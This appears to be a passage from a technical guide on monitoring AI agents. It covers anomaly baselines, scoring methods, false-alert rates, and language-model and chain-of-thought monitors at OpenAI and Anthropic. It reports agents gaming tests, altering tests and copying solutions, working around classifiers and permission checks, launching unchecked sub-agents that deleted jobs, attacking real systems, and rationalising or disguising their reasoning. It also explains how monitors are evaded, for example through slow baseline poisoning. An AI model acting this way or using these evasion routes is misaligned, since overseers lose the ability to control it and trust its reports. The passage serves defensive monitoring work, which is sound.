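Suppose the old and new invoice agents each process the same 500 old invoices, and on 35 of them they make different choices about whether to pay, refuse or ask the accounts department. D is then 7 per cent. Someone should inspect those 35 cases, but D alone is little evidence of a change between versions, because the same version can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou on two older models, which gave a different answer 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time when asked again. The operator should therefore run the old version twice on the same invoices and compare the rate at which its two runs differ with D. D also misses changes within an outcome, so if both versions schedule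 a payment but send it to different accounts, they count as agreeing.

### Slow drift

A rolling baseline, which continually replaces old data with new, adapts to both harmless and harmful changes. Suppose the invoice agent reads an average of 40 records an hour, and this average rises by one each day. After 24 days it is 64, although it never rose by more than a sixth of a standard deviation in a day.

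Sharif calls deliberately exploiting this weakness "baseline poisoning" and requires two baselines, covering about 24 hours and 90 days, with an alert if they diverge. This helps, but the drift also affects the longer baseline. By day 24, its mean has risen from 40 to about 43 and its standard deviation from 6 to about 9, so an hour with 64 reads is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean instead of four. If the agent's reading rises by one record an hour every ten days, the gap between the two baselines never exceeds about five records.

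A fixed baseline that only a person can replace does not have this problem. But it goes out of date as the company gains suppliers, and this harmless growth will trigger alerts until someone replaces it. A baseline for a measure such as records read per invoice needs replacing less often, because the measure doesn't change with the volume of work.

Nobody has good figures for how well these defences work against slow change. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for threats that build up over several sessions.

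### An agent misaligned from its first day

Comparing an agent with its own past can reveal only changes in its behaviour, so it can miss an agent that has been misaligned from the start. Suppose the invoice agent has always marked unconfirmed changes as confirmed. Its 20-day table then contains 30 direct steps from looking up a supplier to changing bank details, so the monitor treats that step as normal. If a developer fixed the fault, the corrected agent would trigger an alert.

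Sharif concedes that AEBA can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline, and recommends checking the model and its software before deployment. Other designs pay little attention to faults that start in the agent itself. For example, *TraceAegis* (2025), which describes an anomaly detector for agents, identifies user input and tool responses as the two main sources of anomalies.

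Comparing an agent with its peers helps if only that agent is at fault, perhaps because someone made a mistake in its prompt. It is much less useful if the fault is in the model they all share. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) reports an experiment in which coding agents worked alongside a peer that encouraged cheating. Before that peer had posted anything, 155 of 180 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had written a test's expected answer into their code. A monitor that used those agents as its baseline would flag an honest solution as abnormal.

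Comparing an agent with peers that run a different model is a better check. Gemini's covert sabotage, for instance, would have stood out next to the other models' runs. But models also differ in many harmless ways that reviewers would have to sort through. Deng found, for example, that larger models verify their work more often.

Written rules don't depend on the agent's past or its peers, so even on its first day they could expose a change of bank details that has no matching confirmation in the accounts department's records. But they cover only what their author anticipated, and an agent can do harm without breaking them, for example by always paying favoured suppliers early and the rest late. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) makes the related point that even perfect enforcement of hard constraints leaves room for drift in softer ones.

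Before giving a new model any credentials, the operator can also have it process the same invoices as an earlier model that has worked acceptably. Comparing the results may reveal a fault that the earlier model didn't have. The comparison will miss faults the two models share, which are plausible if the same developer trained both in similar ways. It will also miss harmful behaviour that occurs only in situations absent from the test, including behaviour that starts only when a trigger appears.

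An agent's behaviour can match its history, its peers and an earlier model and still be unacceptable, so people also need to examine the baseline runs. Narayanan and Nagaraj require them to approve at least 10 per cent of these runs, or 50 from a baseline of 500. If one run in a hundred contains a fault, there is about a 60 per cent chance that a random sample of 50 will include no faulty runs. Random samples are therefore a poor way to check rare, dangerous actions. For the invoice agent, a reviewer could instead compare all 30 changes of bank details with the accounts department's records.

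## Scoring departures from normal behaviour

Once an operator has a baseline it trusts, a program can score each new action, hour or run by how far it departs from that baseline and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually compare scoring methods by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An operator also needs to know the precision, the share of alerts that flag actual harm, because when harm is rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alerts.

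### Distance from the mean

The simplest score is the one that put an hour with 64 supplier look-ups four standard deviations above the invoice agent's mean. To combine several measures, a monitor can express each as a number of standard deviations from its own mean, written z, and take the root mean square:

score = √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) ÷ d)

where d is the number of measures. An hour that is four standard deviations out on look-ups and exactly average on three other measures scores √(16 ÷ 4) = 2. With fifteen other average measures it scores only 1, which is typical of an ordinary hour. Adding irrelevant measures can therefore hide a real problem.

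This formula also ignores measures that normally move together. The invoice agent schedules about as many payments as it looks up suppliers, so an hour with 48 look-ups and 32 payments is strange. But if both measures have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6, each is only 1.3 standard deviations from its mean. The Mahalanobis distance, D, corrects for this. For two measures with correlation ρ,

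D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

If the correlation is 0.95, D is 8.4 for the strange hour and 1.4 for a merely busy hour with 48 look-ups and 48 payments.

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used the root-mean-square distance to find customer-service agents that had failed without any error message. They measured activations, the numbers inside the model as it decides on its next step, and built their baseline only from successful runs. They scored each run by its most unusual step, so that a long stretch of normal work couldn't dilute the score.

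Of the 660 runs, 596 had failed. The activations gave an AUROC of 0.787, but counting the steps in each run gave 0.716. On a smaller set of runs without any tool errors, the activations gave only 0.624. Most of the failed agents had given up before finishing, which is an error and not misalignment. An operator that rents a model from a provider usually can't see its activations.

### Improbable sequences

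Hourly totals don't capture the order of an agent's calls, but the invoice agent's transition table does. It gives each step a probability p, based on the call before it. A monitor can score a run by adding up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

score = Σ −ln pᵢ

Suppose the monitor assigns a probability of 0.9 to looking up a supplier after opening an invoice, and 0.001 to changing the supplier's bank details straight after the look-up. The agent has never skipped the accounts department in this way, but the monitor can't use a probability of zero, because the score would be infinite. The two steps together score

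−ln 0.9 − ln 0.001 = 0.105 + 6.908 = 7.01

Two steps with a probability of 0.9 would score 0.21.

A long run can also score 7 with nothing odd in it, because 67 common steps add up to about that much. Dividing the score by the number of steps can hide a rare step, which in a run of 100 steps would raise the average only from 0.11 to 0.17. The monitor can avoid both problems by scoring a few consecutive steps at a time. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a simpler method for monitoring people, devices and services, which raises an alert whenever an event isn't among those most likely to follow the previous one.

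Predicting an agent's next behaviour from its current one alone seems to lose little information. *Taxi* (2026) sorted the steps of agents that inspect code for vulnerabilities into 29 behaviours. Knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits, equivalent to narrowing 18 equally likely options to 10. Also knowing the previous behaviour removed at most another 0.02 bits. But even a full history of behaviours would not expose an invoice agent that asks the accounts department and then ignores the answer.

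An improbable step may be a good one. After executing a step, the agent studied by Deng verified its work only 2.1% of the time, so verification would score −ln 0.021 = 3.86, ten times as much as executing again. A monitor would therefore flag an unusually careful agent as suspicious.

### Isolation forests and autoencoders

An isolation forest finds cases that are easy to separate from the rest. Each case is a list of measures. Those in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* include the number of actions, refusals and destinations in an hour. The algorithm picks a measure at random, picks a random cut-off between its lowest and highest values, and splits the cases into two groups. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every case is alone.

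Unusual cases tend to end up alone after fewer splits. If the invoice agent makes between 0.95 and 1.05 look-ups per invoice in normal hours but 1.6 in one hour, a random cut-off on that measure has an 85 per cent chance of isolating the odd hour at once. The algorithm repeats the whole process many times and calculates

score = 2^(−h ÷ c)

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the case and c is the number expected for a data set of that size. For the invoice agent's 100 logged hours, c is about 8.4. An hour that takes 8.4 splits scores 0.5, and one that takes three scores 0.78.

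An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each case into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. If its developers train it only on normal behaviour, it should rebuild normal cases well and odd ones badly. *AegisUI* (2026) takes this approach to the messages that agents send to build user interfaces. The score is the average squared error:

score = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ÷ d

where x̂ᵢ is the rebuilt value of measure xᵢ. An autoencoder for the invoice agent might learn that look-ups and payments are nearly equal, and store one number for both. It would then rebuild the hour with 48 look-ups and 32 payments as 40 and 40, an average squared error of 64. It would rebuild the busy hour with 48 of each almost perfectly.

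Some autoencoders read a sequence of steps instead of a list of totals. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes one that takes 32 milliseconds, compared with 556 to 734 for language models doing the same job. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) was 0.88 to 0.94 on synthetic benchmarks. The language models scored up to 0.95. The tests also suggest that isolation forests miss differences in meaning between trajectories.

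Comparing detectors by AUROC can lead an operator to choose the wrong one. Rimal (2026), in *The Metric That Misleads*, tested several detectors on simulated records of 18 months of activity by about 1,000 employees, some of whom attacked their employer. An isolation forest had an AUROC of 0.799, slightly better than the 0.770 of an autoencoder that read a week of activity at a time. But with the false positive rate set at 5 per cent, the autoencoder caught 14.9 per cent of the attacks, while the forest caught only 4.4 per cent, less than the 5 per cent that random alerts would have caught.

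In a companion study, Rimal tested whether detectors built for human insiders also work on AI agents. Rimal converted employee records and agent traces into a shared set of behavioural measures, and tested an isolation forest, an autoencoder and a clustering method in thirteen experiments across five domains. An isolation forest trained on 329,000 user-days (one employee's activity for one day) retained 97 per cent of its detection power on agent traces. On benchmarks of tool calls, it reached 104.8 per cent of the detection power of a detector trained on that kind of data.

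The detectors therefore seem to transfer well from employees to agents, but a retention rate doesn't measure how well they worked on employees. An isolation forest that catches 4.4 per cent of attacks among employees would be of little use even if it performed just as well on agents.

In Rimal's tests, the AUROC for tool misuse was between 0.81 and 0.94 on 500 trajectories from ATBench, an agent-safety benchmark. On synthetic agent traces it was about 0.52, which is close to chance. Rimal concludes that the low score was an artefact of how the synthetic data had been made.

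### Profiles and classifiers of whole trajectories

*TraceAegis* builds a profile of an agent's normal work from the tool calls recorded at a gateway. It first arranges the tools in levels according to which calls lead to which others, and puts tools on the same level if the agent uses them in either order. It then divides normal runs into short paths through these levels. Finally, a language model summarises the paths into rules, such as referring patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. The system raises an alert if a new run contains an unfamiliar path or follows a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

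The test used two simulated agents, one directing patients to clinic departments and one submitting purchase requests. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Half the abnormal traces contained new sequences caused by malicious tasks or tool responses. The others followed familiar sequences but made no sense, such as when the agent sent a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

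Using DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic traces and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing traces. Without the profile, the same model caught 233 of the clinic traces. The published precision and accuracy imply false positive rates of about 3 per cent for the clinic and 7 per cent for purchasing. Removing the levels reduced the F1 score for the clinic from 0.965 to 0.756, so a large part of the benefit comes from dividing the work into short, stable pieces.

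TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's testers produced by attacking one of its working agents. That agent followed a fixed five-stage workflow. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) points out that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario, so it would be harder to use on an agent whose work varies.

Another approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of good and bad trajectories. Bad examples are scarce, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made their own for *TrajAD*. They took successful trajectories, inserted a fault at one step of each, and had a language model write the remaining steps as if the fault had happened. The faults were mistakes that made the task fail, redundant steps, and steps taken after the agent should have stopped. The resulting data set, TrajBench, pairs 31,742 faulty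 trajectories with the originals.

They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to classify trajectories and identify the first faulty step. Training raised its precision from 79.1 to 82.9 per cent and its true positive rate from 69.0 to 82.5 per cent. It improved the model's ability to locate the fault much more. The trained model identified the right step, with a roughly matching description of the error, in 53.8 per cent of cases, against 5.5 per cent for the untrained one. A version trained without tasks in simulated physical environments detected faults in those tasks almost as well as a version trained on them, but was worse at locating the faults.

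Classifiers don't always transfer this well. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five classifiers on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic trajectories, and tested them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. Both data sets contain agents hijacked through prompt injection. None of the five did better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52.

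One of them, which uses the full text of each trajectory, reached 0.996 when trained and tested within AgentDojo. But five fixed attack phrases occurred in 99.6 per cent of the hijacked runs and in no harmless ones. The classifier had probably learned to recognise these phrases, and that would not help it detect an attack worded differently, or a misaligned agent that nobody had attacked. A monitor that used a language model to judge whether each action served the user's request did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.93.

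### Comparing groups of agents

None of these experiments provides clear evidence about misaligned agents. Their abnormal behaviour came mainly from simulated employees, synthetic attacks, inserted faults and agents that gave up. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) instead studied misbehaviour that agents came up with themselves.

Hodoscope doesn't need a list of misbehaviours or a description of normal work. It compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same tasks, and points reviewers to actions that are much more common in one group. A language model first summarises each action in general terms, so that searches for a function in two different programs look alike. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and calculates for each point

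difference = density of the group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Reviewers start with points where the difference is large, and the tool suggests points from across the map so that reviewers don't see the same action repeatedly.

The researchers used Hodoscope on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents have to rewrite code that the benchmark's creators have removed from a project. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of actions in which the agent searched the project's history. The agent had been copying the original code from there, which was possible because of a flaw in the benchmark that nobody had reported. After the maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

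Hodoscope also rediscovered two known problems. A coding model called iQuest had similarly looked up solutions in a project's history, and GPT-5 had altered tests to pass impossible tasks. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to inspect, on average, before finding the first confirmed case.

| Data | Hodoscope | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 on Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on impossible tasks | 4 | 91 |
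| iQuest on coding tasks | 3 | 29 |

This behaviour fits the broad definition of misalignment. The searches of project history made up 2 per cent of iQuest's actions, which was enough to form clusters. Because they were so common, an ordinary search for outliers within iQuest's own record might have missed them. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Hodoscope works less well when the misbehaviour is very rare or equally common in every group. A single diverted payment, for example, would probably not form a visible cluster.

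### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions and flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones:

true alerts = 100 × 0.90 = 90

false alerts = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) = 0.9 per cent

Fewer than one alert in a hundred flags a harmful action. If each alert takes five minutes to check, reviewers will spend about 840 hours finding 90 harmful actions. The invoice agent would take five years to make a million calls, but a company with 1,250 such agents would make that many every day.

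The general formula is

precision = π × TPR ÷ (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of cases that are harmful, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. Published tests hide the effect of π because they contain so many harmful cases. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16 and 86 per cent of the test data. TraceAegis had a precision of 97 per cent on the clinic agent, when half of the test cases were abnormal. If only one case in a hundred were abnormal, the same error rates would give a precision of about 23 per cent.

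Abbasi and colleagues calculated that if 2 per cent of runs were hijacked, one of their detectors, with an AUROC of 0.879, would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The detector flagged 12 per cent of ordinary harmless runs but 39 per cent of those the benchmark's creators had designed to be difficult. A company whose agents do a lot of unusual but legitimate work should therefore expect more false alerts than a test on routine tasks suggests.

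### Reducing the number of false alerts

The operator can raise the threshold, but the monitor will then miss more harmful actions. The invented figures below show how many it misses, again for a million actions of which 100 are harmful.

| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 75 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 50 | 100 | 33% |

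Setting a high threshold reliably takes a lot of harmless data. To be 95 per cent confident that the false positive rate is below 0.01 per cent, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless actions without an alert, or 38 days of the invoice agent's work. Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold to flag 10 per cent of successful runs. With only 64 such runs, they could not reliably have set it to flag much less than 2 per cent.

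A threshold can also stop working when the agent's tools change. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools that one detector recognised, its false positive rate rose from 19 to 66 per cent at the same threshold. The operator should therefore recheck the threshold whenever an agent gets new tools.

If harmful actions tend to occur in the same runs, grouping alerts by run can help much more than raising the threshold. Suppose the million actions form 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, and ten of those runs contain ten harmful actions each. With the low threshold, a harmless run has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alert, so reviewers who open every run with an alert will read about 6,300 harmless runs. If they open only runs with five or more alerts, they will read about 34 harmless runs and almost certainly all ten harmful ones, which raises precision to 23 per cent.

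This calculation assumes that false alerts are independent, but they often aren't. An invoice agent auditing supplier records might trigger dozens of false alerts in one run, though grouping them would at least let a reviewer dismiss them together. The rule also fails when each harmful run contains only one harmful action. If the 100 harmful actions were spread across 100 runs, requiring five alerts would catch fewer than two of them.

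The operator can also combine signals from different places, as Hugging Face did during the July 2026 intrusion. Suppose a second monitor, using a different log, flags 60 per cent of harmful actions and 1 per cent of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the first monitor's, both will flag 54 of the 100 harmful actions and about 100 harmless ones. Counting only actions that both monitors flag raises precision from 0.9 to 35 per cent, but the operator misses 46 harmful actions instead of 10.

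Two signals add much less when they share a cause. For example, a legitimate audit of supplier records would increase both the number of look-ups and the amount of data the agent reads, so both would often raise false alerts together. Adding signals into one score is more flexible than requiring an alert from each, because one very strong signal can raise an alert on its own. Naagarajan and Streif found that equal weights worked almost as well as weights chosen using known failures, with AUROCs of 0.859 and 0.862.

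Alerts also differ in how much harm they could indicate. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data in which fixed rules ranked each finding by severity. The rules sent 243 findings to people and left 10,210 to automated monitoring, reducing the number for human review by a factor of 43. Such rules are risky if they rely only on how unusual an action looks, because a person should review a change of bank details even if it looks normal.

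## Using a language model to judge actions and reasoning

Whether the invoice agent should have changed a supplier's bank details depends on what the accounts department said. Developers can't tell this from a deviation score, but a language model can read the department's reply, so they now use a second model as a monitor.

### What the monitor reads and returns

Suppose the invoice agent asks the accounts department to confirm a supplier's new account. The department answers that the supplier never requested one, and the agent changes the account anyway. An anomaly detector would not flag this, because the agent made its usual calls in the usual order. A language model asked whether the change serves the task should flag it, because the department's answer gave the agent a reason not to make the change. Conversely, an anomaly detector would flag an unusual but legitimate audit of supplier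 records, while the language model should allow it.

The monitor needs to know the task, the operator's limits, the action and the steps that led to it. If it receives only the tool call, it will read "confirmed = yes", which the agent wrote itself, and have no reason to object. Some monitors also receive the agent's written reasoning. The monitor's instructions then ask whether the action serves the task within the limits, and fix the form of the answer. For the change above, it might return:

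```
verdict:     block
severity:    high
limit:       change bank details only after accounts confirms
evidence:    accounts, 10:41: "The supplier did not ask for this"
```

Some monitors quote evidence, which a reviewer can check in seconds instead of reading the whole run. Others return a score, so the operator can choose the threshold.

If the monitor runs before an action, the harness holds the tool call until the monitor returns a verdict. This can prevent harm, but it delays every call the monitor checks. A monitor that reads the record during the run avoids the delay but may stop the agent a few steps too late. A monitor that reads finished runs can be slower and more thorough, but the money may be gone by then. The invoice agent changes bank details only 30 times in 20 days, so its operator could hold each change for a careful check and review the other calls overnight.

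### OpenAI's auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and which computers it can contact. It has to ask for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users approve commands they don't understand, or get so frustrated by the requests that they remove the limits altogether. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command that began with "python".

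Auto-review sends the requests to a separate Codex agent instead. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, lists the main triggers: commands that need wider permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the permitted folders, app calls that require approval, and visits to new websites. The reviewer reads the exact action proposed and a shortened transcript. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.

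The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives its reasons. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer can approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it. After a denial, Codex tells the agent to find a safer approach or ask the user, and not to pursue the same result by another route. Codex interrupts the agent's work after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

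Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person therefore had to deal with three requests instead of 720. False alarms are much less of a burden in this design than when someone has to read every alert, because a wrongly denied agent can often find another way to do its work.

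The researchers measured detection mostly on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions, such as sending data somewhere the user hadn't intended or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3 per cent of actions caused by three types of prompt injection. That rate fell to 90.2 per cent when the researchers added attacks that deleted or altered data, although they often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it let through were not serious. On the hard version of a benchmark called MonitoringBench, the reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1 per cent of runs. The result for overeager actions is the most relevant to misalignment, because no outside party directs the agent in those cases.

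The reviewer also approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If the users were always right, its false positive rate was 0.9 per cent. The true rate may be lower, since users sometimes approve requests they shouldn't.

The main weakness is that many actions are never reviewed, including 93 per cent of those in the 10,000-action example. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review is not a defence against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox. They also found cases in their tests where the reviewer could be misled into approving a command. For the invoice agent, a boundary around files and network addresses would not help, because the agent needs the payment system for its ordinary work. The operator would instead have to require a review for every change of bank details.

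### Anthropic's blocking monitors

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a stricter response that the company adopted for high-risk tests of its models. A classifier looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training, where a model may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the behaviour if being caught lowers its reward.

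Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a milder monitor called auto mode. It checks each proposed action that no rule already allows. If it denies an action, it returns the reason to the agent and lets it continue working. After three denials in a row, it prompts the user.

Anthropic later tested auto mode on the records of three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. It would have blocked 66 per cent of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55 per cent of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7 per cent of those by an internal research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's record looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and auto mode was instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. Checking whether an action serves the task is much less useful when the task is to attack a computer.

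Even a 7 per cent detection rate could stop most harmful runs if the first flag ended the task. If flags are independent, a run of 50 harmful actions would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one:

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ = 0.97

If a monitor ends the task whenever it flags an action, a false positive rate of 1 per cent per action would end 39 per cent of harmless 50-action runs. Such a monitor therefore needs a much lower false positive rate than one that only denies the flagged action.

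Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. This is weak evidence about how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour, because Anthropic developed the monitors in response to these incidents.

### Reviewing finished work at Anthropic

Anthropic checks much of its internal agents' work only after it is done. Its April 2026 risk update describes two monitors, both using Claude Opus 4.6. They examine completions, the pieces of text a model produces, typically one for each step of a run. One monitor reads only the completion, including the reasoning, and covers every completion with extended reasoning from most employees' agents in the most common harnesses. The other also reads the prompt, which contains earlier steps. It samples 25 per cent of the steps in which an agent takes an action in those harnesses, but only 0.2 per cent of other internal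 traffic that shows signs of tool use (Anthropic calls this the API traffic).

Sampling works better on long runs than these percentages suggest, because one sample may show the monitor many earlier steps. If 25 per cent of actions are sampled, a run of ten actions has a 94 per cent chance of being checked at least once. If 0.2 per cent are sampled, a run of 100 actions has only an 18 per cent chance.

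Anthropic tested two versions of the monitor that reads prompts. One gave its verdict immediately, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows how much of each test set each version flagged. SHADE-Arena and Minimal-LinuxBench are tests in which an agent has a hidden side task as well as its main one.

| Material | Immediate verdict | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
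| SHADE-Arena attempts, including the agent's reasoning | 94% | 97% |
| Successful side tasks in Minimal-LinuxBench | 70% | 93% |
| The best attack strategy a METR tester devised | about 0% | about 0% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

When the monitor reasoned first, it detected more misbehaviour in all three simulated sets, but it also flagged about three times as much ordinary traffic. Most ordinary traffic is presumably harmless, so the last row roughly indicates the false positive rate. The METR result means the monitor can fail completely against someone who studies it for weeks. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses unless it were told about them. Detection was also worse in some tests with very long transcripts.

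Even at 1 per cent, the monitor flags far more than people can read. A second stage discards 95 per cent of the flags and summarises the rest, and researchers then review about 50 trajectories a week. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an exercise into a day's traffic, the second stage kept four. However, it discarded two real incidents that the first stage had flagged, in which Claude Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. Anthropic thinks the second stage probably missed them because it concentrates on more catastrophic risks.

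The agents and monitors are all Claude models, so a monitor might share an agent's fault or cover for the agent. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview would overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself and observed nothing concerning, but it describes the tests as small and probably not very realistic. An operator can reduce this risk by using a monitor from another developer.

### What the offline review found

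The reported rates of misbehaviour are low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the system card that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview, lists four:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Getting around restrictions | under 0.01% |
| Giving sub-agents extra permissions | under 0.01% |
| Clear dishonesty | under 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised data transfer | under 0.0002% |

Anthropic's risk update gives the same figure for cases where the model was dishonest about an unwanted action or tried to make it harder to notice. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none were found for the final version of the model.

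Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it also started sub-agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions, and all were attempts to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no openly malicious actions, long-term strategic deception or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

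A rate of 0.01 per cent would still mean 100 cases in a million completions. The figures also include only what the monitors found, so they could be far too low for behaviour that the monitors detect badly or that happens where there is no monitoring.

An incident at Anthropic shows why monitoring coverage matters. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor covered by the offline monitors. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a monitoring record.

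### What written reasoning adds

Chain-of-thought monitoring can reveal why an agent acted. If the invoice agent writes "accounts hasn't replied, but marking this as confirmed will clear the queue", the monitor can detect the false confirmation even though the tool call looks normal.

An agent's reasoning can be informative even when it doesn't state the agent's aim. Using only the agent's reasoning, Anthropic's completion-only monitor flagged 96 per cent of SHADE-Arena conversations that researchers had selected for stealthiness. It flagged 97 per cent of conversations from which they had removed direct discussion of the side task, but only 72 per cent of synthetic reasoning about high-stakes work. In some of the cases it missed, the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the model's reasoning as consistently readable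 and generally predictive of its behaviour.

OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitors alongside auto-review. The monitors examine reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. Before the attack on Hugging Face, they focused on internal coding work. OpenAI has since extended them to training and evaluations of its frontier models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. It says the current system would have caught the attack more than a day before the breach.

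### When the reasoning misleads

An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran its offline monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, no more than the April version had flagged in ordinary traffic. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor judged its actions to be permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

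Removing the reasoning can also make the monitor less effective. In the incident with the internal research model, the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. An operator could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and raise an alert if either version flags the action. This would take roughly twice the compute and produce more false alarms, but it would have caught both incidents.

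Investigators, like the monitor, can rely too much on what a model says it believes. In July 2026 Anthropic said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed.

To test Mythos 5's stated belief, Anthropic edited the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from those points. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown individual tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see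 its answer.

These results suggest that the model's belief was at least partly a rationalisation. A monitor should therefore check the claims an agent makes in its reasoning. If the invoice agent writes that someone confirmed a change by phone, the monitor should look for a record of the confirmation.

Training can make reasoning less reliable too. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while continuing to act on them. Anthropic found that configuration errors in its training environments had caused some runs to train on the model's chain of thought. The affected models included Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's system card. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and added safeguards against a repeat.

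A model that can control its reasoning might also disguise it deliberately. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI began measuring this ability with GPT-5.4 Thinking, and that an accompanying study found almost all reasoning models lacked it. That finding may already be out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI has released data and code for measuring how well a model's reasoning can be monitored, so developers could repeat the tests on each new model.

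### Monitors that read activations

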